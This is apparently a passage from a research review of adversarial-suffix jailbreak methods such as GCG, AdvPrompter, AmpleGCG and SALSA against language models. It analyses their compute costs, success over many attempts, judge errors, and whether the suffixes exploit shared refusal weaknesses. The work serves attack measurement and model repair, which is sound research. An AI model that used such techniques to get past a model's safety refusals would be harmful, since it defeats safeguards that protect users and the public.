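This estimate assumes that the search ran on the same type of GPU as the training and that one training run was enough. If each search used both GPUs, the estimate would be 47. It also leaves out the extra searches and training for the warm start against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even so, the GPU time saved on the 104 requests in the paper's test set would roughly have offset the time spent on a single training run.

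Part of this efficiency comes from AdvPrompter's own search. Training went through 312 requests ten times, for about 3,120 searches. The total training time works out to at most 37 GPU-seconds per search, compared with more than 20 minutes for GCG. But the search cannot replace the generator, because it depends on the trained generator's proposals.

AmpleGCG costs much more to set up. Liao and Sun ran 445 searches to gather its training data. If each took as long as a search on the test requests, 1.22 hours on one GPU, the total is

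$$C_{\text{gather}} \approx 445 \times 1.22 \approx 543 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

Dividing that total by the 1.22 GPU-hours saved per request gives a break-even of about 445 requests. This matches the number of searches because a generator trained on a record of finished searches must replace at least that many to break even, however fast it generates suffixes. The 127 searches that found nothing against Llama-2-7B-Chat also count, at about 155 GPU-hours.

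The 543 GPU-hours are also an estimate, probably a low one, because they exclude fine-tuning and the filter. To filter the candidates, Liao and Sun ran every one on the target and judged the reply. At 192,000 candidates per search, that is about 85 million replies. Scoring a candidate during the search means processing perhaps 50 tokens, while testing it means generating a reply of up to 100. If so, the replies alone would take twice as much computation as the searches, and the break-even number would rise to about 1,300 requests, compared with 200 in Liao and Sun's two main test sets combined.

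Once one team has run the searches, others can reuse the records, as AmpleGCG-Plus and SALSA both did. Someone who obtains a finished generator doesn't need to collect data or train a model, so the generator saves them time from the first request.

The formula also treats a searched suffix and a generated one as equally good. Against Vicuna-7B, per-prompt GCG succeeded on 99.1% of requests with one suffix each, while AdvPrompter succeeded on 33.4%. The two figures come from different requests, but the gap is large. Extra attempts narrow it but add to the generator's cost per request. If running and judging an attempt costs $r$, and the generator needs $k$ attempts where the search needs one, the saving per request shrinks to

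$$c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{write}} - (k-1)\,r.$$

At one second per attempt, 200 attempts add about 3 minutes. That is little compared with a 73-minute search, but a generator that needed 200 attempts would always be slower than a one-minute search.

### Universal suffixes and faster searches

A generator never breaks even on time with a universal suffix, however many requests it handles. The search for a universal suffix also runs only once, after which each new request takes no extra time. In Paulus and colleagues' tests, that search took 5.6 hours with GCG, compared with 32.4 GPU-hours to train AdvPrompter. Liao and Sun report 6 hours for the search and an estimated 543 for their generator. A generator is therefore worth training only if it succeeds more often or produces more varied suffixes.

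The 543 GPU-hours would have been enough for about 90 universal searches. The pool of suffixes from a single search came within five percentage points of AmpleGCG's success rate, so an attacker with the same computing time who cared only about success on the test requests would probably do as well by running a few more searches.

How much faster a generator is than per-prompt search depends mainly on which search it replaces. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts standard GCG at roughly two hours per prompt on A100 and A6000 GPUs. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, measured 18 minutes for standard GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat on an A800, and 13 minutes for their own method, which drops suffix tokens that contribute little during the search.

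*One Leak Away* (2025) reports about 10 minutes for GCG and 3 minutes for its own method, PGP, which attacks a fine-tuned model through the pretrained model it came from. It states that these times exclude one-time preprocessing and training. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes a method that searches for readable text, so the method is a closer competitor to AdvPrompter. Its average times range from 5.3 minutes for Mistral-7B to 37.1 minutes for Llama-3-70B.

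The following estimates keep AdvPrompter's training compute at 32.4 GPU-hours and change only the search. They assume one GPU per search, equally fast GPUs, and one generated suffix per request.

| Search and source | Target | Time per request | Break-even for AdvPrompter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | Vicuna and Llama-2 | about 2 h | 16 |
| GCG, Liao and Sun | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 73 min | 27 |
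| GCG, Mu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 18 min | 107 |
| Mask-GCG, Mu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13 min | 150 |
| GCG, *One Leak Away* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | about 10 min | 195 |
| *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* | Mistral-7B | 5.3 min | 370 |
| PGP, *One Leak Away* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | about 3 min | 650 |
| GCG, Mu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 74 s | 1,620 |
| Mask-GCG, Mu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 63 s | 1,900 |

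The break-even number ranges from 16 to 1,900 requests for the same generator. Much of the spread comes from how long each team ran GCG. Liao and Sun ran 1,000 steps against Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Mu and colleagues ran at most 250. The short times on Vicuna-7B suggest that Mu and colleagues' searches stopped once they had succeeded, which happens early on a weakly defended model. A generator saves the most time on targets that are hard to attack by search, provided that the generator succeeds on them.

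Liao and Sun's results include another search, AutoDAN, that could change the comparison. This is the genetic search by Liu and colleagues, not the method of the same name that Paulus and colleagues tested. Liao and Sun list its time as 14 minutes. If that covers all 100 requests, as the other times do, AutoDAN took about 8 seconds per request, and AmpleGCG would need roughly 400,000 requests to make up the time spent on its searches. But *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 838 seconds, or about 14 minutes, for one successful attack on Qwen3-8B by a method called AutoDAN. Liao and Sun's figure may therefore be the time for a single request, in which case AmpleGCG would need about 2,300 requests.

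The same 2026 paper measures speed in seconds per successful attack, which is more informative than time per suffix because it accounts for failures. Its own attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, takes 10.8 seconds, compared with 6,480 for GCG. The 10.8 seconds does not include training time.

Some papers count search steps instead of time. *SlotGCG* (2026) places the adversarial tokens at vulnerable positions within the prompt instead of only at the end. Against Llama-2-7B, this reduced the average number of GCG steps to success from 138 to 41. Combined with I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, SlotGCG needed 19. If each step takes as long as before, the drop from 138 to 41 makes the search 3.4 times faster. On Mistral-7B, GCG needed only 25 steps, and SlotGCG saved 6.

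Faster searches can also reduce the time needed to collect training data. If Liao and Sun had gathered their record with a search that took a tenth of the time, the searches would have taken 54 GPU-hours instead of 543. The generator would still need at least 445 requests to break even against that search, because the time saved per request shrinks by the same factor. A search that stops at its first success also leaves a much smaller record, so a generator might need training data from more searches.

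### When the target changes

If a developer replaces the target and the old generator stops working, the generator has to be retrained, and the break-even number applies again to the new version. AdvPrompter would need about 94 requests per version to break even with Paulus and colleagues' GCG baseline. A per-prompt search has no training to repeat when the target changes, and finding a new universal suffix takes about 6 more hours.

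Retraining the generator may also restore only part of its earlier success rate. Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to refuse prompts written by AdvPrompter, then continued training the generator against the hardened models. Its success rate recovered to only about a third of what the same procedure had achieved on the original models. For the same number of attempts, the training compute per successful attack would roughly triple.

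A generator like AmpleGCG may need a new set of searches for a new target. Rajput and Subramanyam expect SALSA to need "periodic re-collection and retraining" as safety training changes. But SALSA succeeded on several newer models without retraining, so an attacker might not have to repeat the work for every release.

A developer who tests each release on all 520 AdvBench requests would benefit much more from AdvPrompter's kind of training than from AmpleGCG's. AdvPrompter trains on 312 of the requests, which leaves 208, more than twice the estimated number it needs to break even. AmpleGCG's training data come from searches on 445 requests. If the developer had to repeat those searches for each release, the generator could replace searches on at most the remaining 75.

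## Success over many attempts, and who judges it

SALSA's success rate on Llama-2-13B-Chat rises from 5% with one suffix per request to 96% with 100. Much of the rise occurs because small chances of success add up over many attempts. Judging errors may also account for some of it, since a judge that reads 100 replies to a request has 100 chances to wrongly accept one.

### Small chances added up

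Suppose every attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the expected success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p=5\%$, the first success takes 20 attempts on average, and half of all requests succeed within 14. Rajput and Subramanyam measured SALSA's success at seven suffix counts. The third column below gives the formula's predictions, and the last column gives those of a variant in which some requests are harder than others.

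| Suffixes per request | Measured | All requests at 5% | 80% of requests at 6%, 20% at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% | 51% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% | 67% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 93% |

The formula matches the measurements fairly well up to 35 suffixes but then overestimates success, by 8 points at 50. However, its starting rate of 5% is based on only five successes in 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. For 50 suffixes, the formula predicts 66% success at the low end of that interval and more than 99% at the high end. The measured 84% is well within that range.

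A sharper test is to compute the success rate per suffix that each measurement implies, $p = 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}k)^{1/k}$. This rate is 5.1% for 25 suffixes, 3.6% for 50 and 3.2% for 100. If all requests were equally hard, these figures would differ only by chance. The decline hints that some requests are harder than others, though a single rate of about 4% is still just consistent with every measurement's confidence interval.

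The shortfall at 100 suffixes nearly disappears in Rajput and Subramanyam's five repeats of that test, whose average of 98.6% implies a rate of 4.2% per attempt. (The run with 96% cannot be one of the five, since no five whole percentages that include 96 have that average and a standard deviation of only 1.1 points.)

### Hard requests and repetitive suffixes

Paulus and colleagues report AdvPrompter's success rate after one attempt and after ten. The second figure falls much further short of what the formula predicts from the first.

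| Target model | Measured ASR@1 | Predicted ASR@10 | Measured ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% | 88.6% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | over 99.9% | 96.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, warm start | 12.5% | 73.7% | 46.1% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. With 104 test requests, the 95% interval for Vicuna-7B's 33.4% success rate extends down to about 25%, and even at that rate the expected success after ten attempts would be 94%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the low end of the interval is 7.5%, and the expected success would be 54%.

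The natural explanation is that requests differ in difficulty. If request $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, then over $N$ requests

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

Attacks on easy requests succeed in the first few attempts, and later attempts help only with the hard requests that remain. In the last column of SALSA's table, the average rate is still 5%, but after 50 attempts, attacks have succeeded on 95% of the easier requests and only 39% of the harder ones. For a given average rate, differences between requests can only lower ASR@k, because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$.

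Repeated attempts can also help little when the generator writes similar suffixes. AdvPrompter draws each suffix afresh, so its attempts on request $i$ are independent given $p_i$, the probability that one attempt succeeds. But if it nearly always writes the same suffix for a request, $p_i$ is close to 0 or 1, and ten attempts do hardly better than one. The shortfall therefore comes from both requests that are hard for any suffix and requests for which the generator keeps repeating a suffix that fails, and ASR@1 and ASR@10 alone cannot distinguish them.

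AmpleGCG violates the assumption of independence, because Liao and Sun sampled suffixes with group beam search, which deliberately makes those in a batch differ from one another. With 50 suffixes per request, the attack broke 83% of requests, and about 4.5 different suffixes worked on each of those. Roughly 7% of all attempts therefore succeeded, which would have been enough to break 98% of requests if all had been equally hard. Even though the suffixes were made to differ, some requests were much harder to break than others.

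A success rate that rises with the number of attempts is also poor evidence that training taught a generator much. Paulus and colleagues gave the task to Llama-2-7B without training it on suffixes, and its success rate against Vicuna-7B still rose with more attempts. AdvPrompter, their trained generator, did better at each number of attempts and levelled off at around ten attempts.

### An equal number of attempts

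Liao and Sun's main comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat is between AmpleGCG, which succeeds on 99% of requests with 200 suffixes per request, and GCG's best universal suffix, which succeeds on 39% with one attempt. By the formula, a generator whose suffixes worked once in 400 attempts would also reach 39% with 200 tries, and one whose suffixes worked 2.3% of the time would reach 99%. The comparison therefore can't show that an individual generated suffix is effective. On average, only about 5.5% of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes worked on a given request, so the universal suffix was about seven times as successful per attempt.

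ASR@1 and ASR@200 can both be useful, but a comparison has to use the same one for both methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about attacks rest on success rates that are not comparable for this reason, or on measurements of low validity.

The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to give each method the same number of replies from the target. When Liao and Sun kept 257 suffixes from a universal GCG search instead of one, most of the generator's lead disappeared. Paulus and colleagues tested every method with both one attempt and ten. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN led AdvPrompter 63.2% to 33.4% with one attempt but trailed slightly with ten. Each AutoDAN suffix is much more likely to work, but the suffixes seem to succeed on largely the same requests, so trying more of them adds less.

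The ranking of two methods can therefore change with the budget. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal with two attacks that don't use suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the request led one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 points, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 replies per request and the fiction attack had one. With a limit of five replies for both, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. This limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not account for the whole reversal. Plotting ASR against $k$ avoids having to choose one budget.

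Equal replies do not mean equal cost, but fixing their number separates the quality of the suffixes from the persistence of the attacker.

An equal-budget test also needs a control without any suffix. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, with the model sampling its replies at random, as chat software normally does. Every request succeeded at least once when replies were checked against a list of refusal phrases, but only half did under a stricter judge. Liao and Sun and Paulus and colleagues avoided this effect by having the target always choose its most probable token, so that an unchanged request always gets the same reply. If a commercial chatbot samples its replies, part of a generator's success after 100 attempts could come from asking 100 times.

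### What different judges accept

The choice of judge can change a success rate as much as the number of attempts can. Nguyen and colleagues scored GCG's attacks with three different judges, using one reply per request. Against Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate was 34% according to a phrase list, 18% according to Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions, and 4% according to a classifier trained on human preferences. Against Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the rates were 74%, 28% and 24%.

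No judge was the strictest for every attack. The classifier found no successes for the nested-fiction attack, while Qwen3-30B accepted 37%. For an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the classifier accepted 63%, Qwen3-30B 3%, and the phrase list 96%. Many of these replies contain no refusal because the model treated the task as translation. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

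Readable suffixes can also make a phrase list miscount, by changing what the user is asking for. In an example from Paulus and colleagues, AdvPrompter's suffix turns a request for help carrying out cyberbullying into a request for help recognizing it. The reply is harmless but contains no refusal, so the phrase list counts it as a success. Paulus and colleagues therefore rescored the results for two targets with StrongREJECT, using GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell below gives the result for one attempt, then for ten.

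| Method | Vicuna-7B, phrase list | Vicuna-7B, StrongREJECT | Mistral-7B, phrase list | Mistral-7B, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 33.4 / 87.5 | 22.7 / 72.8 | 54.3 / 96.1 | 35.1 / 85.5 |
| Universal AutoDAN | 63.2 / 84.9 | 51.7 / 71.7 | 51.9 / 86.5 | 23.4 / 71.3 |
| Universal GCG | 36.7 / 82.7 | 46.0 / 69.0 | 46.2 / 99.0 | 41.4 / 89.3 |

Paulus and colleagues conclude that StrongREJECT lowers all methods' scores by 10 to 15% and leaves their order unchanged. This is about right for ten attempts but wrong for one attempt on Mistral-7B, where AdvPrompter leads under the phrase list and GCG leads under StrongREJECT. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's single-attempt score rises by 9 points under StrongREJECT, perhaps because some replies include a phrase from the list but comply anyway. These changes suggest that the phrase list overstates the success of AdvPrompter's readable suffixes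 more than that of GCG's gibberish, at least for single attempts.

The StrongREJECT figures also differ from success rates because the judge gives partial credit. It scores each reply from 0 to 1, with about 0.5 for harmful content in the form of a story or joke, and Paulus and colleagues kept the highest score from the ten attempts. A result of 72.8 could mean full compliance on 73% of requests or partial compliance on nearly all of them.

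Kumar and colleagues also applied their two-judge rule to larger numbers of suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rule requires both Beaver-Cost and the HarmBench classifier to accept a reply.

| Suffixes per request | AmpleGCG, Beaver-Cost | AmpleGCG, both judges | AmpleGCG-Plus, Beaver-Cost | AmpleGCG-Plus, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 81% | 96% | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
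| 400 | 99% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

AmpleGCG reaches a 93% success rate with 100 suffixes under one judge, but needs 400 suffixes to reach the same rate under two. With 200 suffixes, the two generators tie at 99% when Beaver-Cost is the only judge, but their success rates differ when the second judge is added.

Some of the lost 9 points may be real successes that the HarmBench classifier missed, so the agreement figure may be too low. That classifier was the stricter judge for Kumar and colleagues, but Rajput and Subramanyam found it more lenient than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open safety classifier from OpenAI. On MaliciousInstruct, a rival method called Weak-to-strong scored 65% with the HarmBench classifier and 28% with OpenAI's.

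Human ratings can give more detail about the content of successful replies. Rajput and Subramanyam asked four researchers to rate Mistral-7B's replies to 20 AdvBench requests, with one reply per request obtained using SALSA and one using AmpleGCG-Plus. On scales from 1 to 5, SALSA's replies averaged 4.62 for relevance to the request, against 3.62 for AmpleGCG-Plus. The averages were 4.26 and 3.65 for fluency, and 4.26 and 3.79 for harmfulness. The gap is widest for relevance, even though SALSA, unlike AmpleGCG-Plus, never sees the request. It is narrowest for harmfulness, although Rajput and Subramanyam describe that gap as the widest.

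The four raters gave 80 ratings per generator on each scale, but these cover only 20 replies, so the comparison is small. Rajput and Subramanyam chose only replies that the automatic judge had already accepted, so the ratings can't be used to correct either generator's success rate. They do show that replies judged successful can differ quite a lot in their value to an attacker, even where both generators score 100%.

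### A judge's errors over a hundred replies

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. Against a target that never complies, the reported success rate after $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If every reply is harmless and a judge wrongly marks each one as harmful with independent probability $f=1\%$, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 1% after one attempt, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200. This judge is accurate enough for ASR@1 but nearly useless for ASR@200.

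Real targets fall between always refusing and often complying. In a made-up example with 100 requests, the target complies with 60 of them on 5% of attempts and never complies with the other 40. The judge recognizes every real success and wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies. After one attempt per request, it counts about four successes, three of them real. After 100 attempts per request, almost all of the 60 have produced a real success, but the judge has also accepted at least one harmless reply for about 25 of the other 40. The measured success rate is then about 85%, while the true rate is about 60%.

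Nguyen and colleagues' test with unchanged requests could contain many such errors. If the stricter judge scored all 100 replies to each request, an error rate of 0.7% would produce the reported 50% even if no reply were harmful. Nguyen and colleagues read the result as a sign of unsafe behaviour that a single refusal hides. They may well be right, but they also found incoherent and unrelated text among the replies.

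Requiring two judges to agree helps most when they make different mistakes. If each judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and their errors are independent, both will make that mistake on about one harmless reply in 10,000. The chance of at least one false success in 200 failed attempts is then about 2%. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's errors, that chance rises to about 63%.

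*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with human labels for about 6,600 replies to direct requests and several kinds of attack, GCG among them. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. All of these replies had already passed another automatic judge, so the set left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is evidence that judges make many errors on replies that another judge has accepted, and those replies decide the score in a test with many attempts. It doesn't imply that judges accept half of all harmless replies.

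The same work finds that attacks which sample many replies benefit most from a judge's errors. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), however, finds that repeated sampling was still much more successful than a single attempt after a correction for false positives, and that it often lost less of its score to the correction. Most successful runs contained several replies judged harmful, so at least one was likely to be truly harmful even if the judge was wrong about another.

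The made-up example shows how both findings can be true. The 60 requests that the target sometimes answers have about six accepted replies each, while the other 40 have one on average. About 16 requests have exactly one accepted reply, and the judge was wrong to accept about 15 of those replies. If a request counted only when the judge accepted at least three replies, the reported rate would be 60%, with about three requests wrongly included and about three missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several accepted replies for each request.

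Kumar and colleagues report that an average of about 7 of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes per request passed both judges, so most of its successes are unlikely to be isolated judging errors. Some requests may still have had only one accepted reply, and counting them would show how much of the 90% success rate depends on the judges having made no mistake.

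## Whether many suffixes mean many weaknesses

Of the 200 suffixes that AmpleGCG writes for a request, about 11 work on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Liao and Sun conclude that the generator uncovers a wide range of vulnerabilities, but several of those suffixes could exploit the same fault. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know how many different faults the 11 suffixes exploit.

The diversity of a set of suffixes can mean three things. String diversity is how much the suffixes differ as text. Coverage is the share of requests for which at least one suffix works, which ASR@k measures. Causal diversity is the number of separate weaknesses in the target model that the suffixes exploit. Two suffixes exploit the same weakness if one narrow repair to the model would stop both.

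Many different suffixes with wide coverage do not necessarily exploit many different weaknesses. Thousands of strings may work for the same reason, and wide coverage may need only one string, as Huang and colleagues' best single suffixes showed.

### What the string measures count

Liao and Sun count unique successful suffixes (USS), the number of different strings that work on a request. They average it over the set $B$ of requests that at least one suffix broke. With $Q(x)$ for the distinct suffixes tried on request $x$, and $J(x,q)=1$ for a success,

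$$\mathrm{USS} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\;\sum_{q\in Q(x)} J(x,q).$$

They measure string diversity by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For $k$ suffixes, the average over all pairs is

$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(q_i,q_j).$$

The unit is probably characters, because the averages reach 79 but the training suffixes are 20 tokens long. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

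| Suffixes | Number per request | Requests broken | Unique successes per broken request | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt GCG, full record | about 192,000 | 16% | about 12,000 | 28 |
| Universal GCG, saved pool | 257 | 94% | 30 | 51 |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 4.5 | 48 |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 11 | 70 |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 38 | 79 |

The full search record has about a thousand times as many successes per broken request as AmpleGCG with 200 suffixes, but less than half the edit distance. Both results follow from how GCG searches, since any two candidates from the same step differ in at most two tokens. If 2% of the 640,000 one-token variants of a working suffix also worked, they would provide 12,800 unique successes, more than the average in the record. The low edit distance suggests that each search spent much of its time modifying a few similar suffixes.

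The universal pool's higher edit distance may likewise result from how the pool was built. It holds only the best candidate from each step, which excludes most near copies. Keeping every candidate would probably have lowered the distance.

The number of unique successes depends heavily on the number of attempts. On the requests they broke, the search record and AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes succeeded about equally often per attempt. The average leaves out requests that no suffix broke, which makes a method look better if it succeeds often on only a few requests. Over all 100 requests, the search record's average falls from 12,000 to about 1,900, while AmpleGCG's stays at about 11. The count also depends on the judge. Under the two-judge rule of Kumar and colleagues, AmpleGCG's 11 successes fall to 7, while AmpleGCG-Plus has 10.

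Edit distance has a different flaw, which is that Liao and Sun computed it over all the suffixes, including those that failed. Random strings would therefore also score well. With 11 successes among 200 suffixes, only 55 of the 19,900 pairs consist of two working suffixes, so the average of 70 comes almost entirely from pairs in which at least one suffix failed.

The average distance between pairs of suffixes also depends on how one samples from the generator. If the suffixes were drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the expected distance would be the same for any number of draws, but AmpleGCG's average rises from 48 with 50 suffixes to 79 with 1,000. The likely cause is group beam search, which penalizes each new suffix for repeating tokens that earlier ones in the batch used at the same position, so a larger batch pushes the suffixes further apart. With 50 suffixes, AmpleGCG is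 slightly less diverse by this measure than the universal pool.

As the batch grows from 50 to 1,000 suffixes and becomes more varied, the share that works on a broken request falls from about 9% to 4%.

### More successes on fewer requests

Liao and Sun also compared three ways of getting suffixes from the same trained generator, using the same target and requests. Ordinary beam search builds many suffixes in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each token. Its outputs tend to be close variants of one another. Group beam search adds the penalty for repeated tokens. Top-p sampling draws each token at random from the most probable candidates.

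| Method | Requests broken, 200 suffixes | Unique successes, 200 suffixes | Requests broken, 1,000 suffixes | Unique successes, 1,000 suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group beam search | 99% | 11 | 100% | 38 |
| Beam search | 94% | 32 | 99% | 142 |
| Top-p sampling | 91% | 15 | 94% | 42 |

With 200 suffixes per request, beam search finds nearly three times as many successful suffixes per broken request as group beam search, but it breaks five fewer requests. Its successes cluster on some requests, and all 200 suffixes fail on six others.

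Liao and Sun suggest that the generator gives most working suffixes a high probability, and beam search finds these quickly. On harder requests, the working suffixes are less probable, so a method that searches more widely is more likely to find them. This also fits the figures for top-p sampling, which produced only 208 different suffixes in 1,000 draws, so most of its attempts were repeats.

The five-request difference is small. Even if group beam search broke every request that beam search did, a sign test on the five remaining requests would give a p-value of 0.06. But group beam search was ahead at all five sample sizes that Liao and Sun tested, so its advantage in coverage is probably real. Ranking the methods by unique successes alone would put beam search far ahead and hide this advantage.

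Better coverage does not show that group beam search found a second weakness, because it may have found stronger suffixes for the same one. Evidence of two weaknesses would be a pair of suffixes, each of which reliably breaks requests that the other cannot. If one suffix breaks every request that another breaks, plus some more, a difference in strength could explain it. Group beam search missed only one request with 200 suffixes, so beam search can have broken at most one request that group beam search did not. These totals are therefore compatible with a single weakness.

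### New strings and shared parts

Researchers also use novelty as a sign of diversity. Liao and Sun treat the lack of overlap between AmpleGCG's suffixes and the search record as new coverage of vulnerabilities. Kumar and colleagues, testing against a defense called circuit breakers, call working suffixes "new vulnerabilities" if they are absent from the training data. Both checks look only for exact matches, so a near copy counts as new. The edit distance from each generated suffix to its nearest training suffix would separate near copies from original strings, but it would not identify a new weakness either.

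Rajput and Subramanyam infer the breadth of SALSA's suffixes from how its success grows with the number of attempts. They argue that a generator with only a few highly reliable suffixes would often succeed within a few samples. SALSA needs dozens, so they conclude that its successes are spread over a broad region of the space it learned. This rules out a few highly reliable suffixes, but many weak suffixes that exploit one weakness, each succeeding on a different small share of requests, would produce the same growth in success.

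SALSA's developers also point to the mixture of English fragments, typesetting commands and program code in its output. Based on a comparison on three requests, they write that GCG suffixes lack this variety. Since they trained SALSA only on GCG suffixes, the mixture almost certainly comes from those suffixes.

A more direct way to find out whether different strings share a cause is to remove parts of a suffix and see what the attack needs. Mu and colleagues did this with Mask-GCG, which gives each token position $i$ a mask value $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's internal representation by it. The search then minimizes

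$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|q|} p_i.$$

The second term pushes every mask value towards zero, while the adversarial loss keeps the values high for tokens the attack depends on. Mask-GCG deletes tokens with low values and restores them if the loss rises.

Mask-GCG cut one 30-token suffix to 18 tokens, but the average cut was much smaller. It shortened plain GCG's 20-token suffixes by an average of 4.1%, which is less than one token, and its 30-token suffixes by 7.5%. For AmpleGCG's suffixes, the averages were 4.5% at 20 tokens and 3.5% at 30. Average success rates hardly changed, though 50 requests per model could be too few to detect a moderate loss. Punctuation and function words tended to have the lowest mask values.

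Even a little redundancy within suffixes can inflate a count of successful ones. If one position in a successful 20-token suffix had no effect, filling it with each of 32,000 tokens would produce 32,000 distinct successes that share the other 19 tokens. Mask-GCG does not show that any position has no effect, because deleting a token is different from replacing it with an arbitrary one. It also prunes tokens during the search, so the remaining tokens can change to compensate.

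In Mask-GCG, Mu and colleagues found that most tokens in a suffix contribute to the attack, so the paper is only weak evidence that many suffixes share a small core. It doesn't show that different suffixes exploit different weaknesses either, because two sets of necessary tokens may have the same effect on the target.

### Measuring causes inside the target

Comparing suffixes by their effects rather than their text requires looking at the target model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG from 100 random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests.

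Their main measurement uses the refusal direction $v$, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. If $a_i$ is the activation for request $i$ alone and $a_{ij}$ the activation after adding suffix $j$, the suffix's push away from refusal is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle a_i, v\rangle - \langle a_{ij}, v\rangle.$$

They also measured how far the suffix moved the activation at right angles to $v$ and how closely the request alone aligned with $v$. They then fit a regression to predict success from all three quantities.

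When the suffix and request were average in other respects, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B, 31 on Vicuna-13B and 37 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only 2.9 on Llama-3.2-1B. Push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna-13B, where the request's alignment with refusal mattered more. Movement at right angles to refusal had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two.

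Thousands of separately started searches thus produced suffixes whose success depends largely on the same kind of movement. This is evidence for a shared cause, at least on three of the models. The three quantities and their interactions explained 19% of the variation in success on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 69% on Qwen2.5-3B. The unexplained variation could come from other weaknesses or from noise.

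The regression alone cannot show that push causes success, because a model about to comply for any reason may have activations that look less like refusal. Ball and colleagues therefore added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2-1B. The results modestly support a causal role. The share of successful pairs rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six weights, but fell at some others.

These measurements reduce each suffix's effect to a few numbers, so they don't show how many weaknesses the suffixes exploit. Two suffixes may have the same measured effect but act through different parts of the network. The measurements also record only the length of the movement at right angles to the refusal direction, so they don't distinguish between equal movements in opposite directions. Researchers could look for several causes in the same data by keeping the full vectors and checking whether they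 form separate clusters.

Attention hijacking, the shared mechanism that Ben-Tov and colleagues found in GCG suffixes, has a similar limit, since suffixes can send different information along the same path. One of their checks partly addresses this by measuring each suffix's contribution along a single direction that separates successful GCG attacks from failed ones, instead of a direction specific to each prompt. The link with universality remained, which suggests the stronger suffixes contribute something similar.

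A finer comparison could use sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses them to study harm and refusal features under several kinds of attack. GCG did not work on either of the two models it studies, so its suffix experiment uses suffixes from Basani and Zhang's collection instead. If two suffixes suppressed different refusal features, that would suggest that they exploit different weaknesses.

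Clusters of vectors or features would still need a causal test. Because a weakness is defined as something that one narrow repair removes, the test could use such repairs. For each working suffix $j$, a researcher would find a small change to the target's internal computation that makes the suffix fail, then apply the same change while testing every other suffix $k$. Let $R_{jk}$ be the share of suffix $k$'s successes that the change found for suffix $j$ stops. If $R_{jk}$ and $R_{kj}$ are both close to 1, the two suffixes probably exploit the same weakness. The number of weaknesses is the smallest number of changes that together stop all the suffixes.

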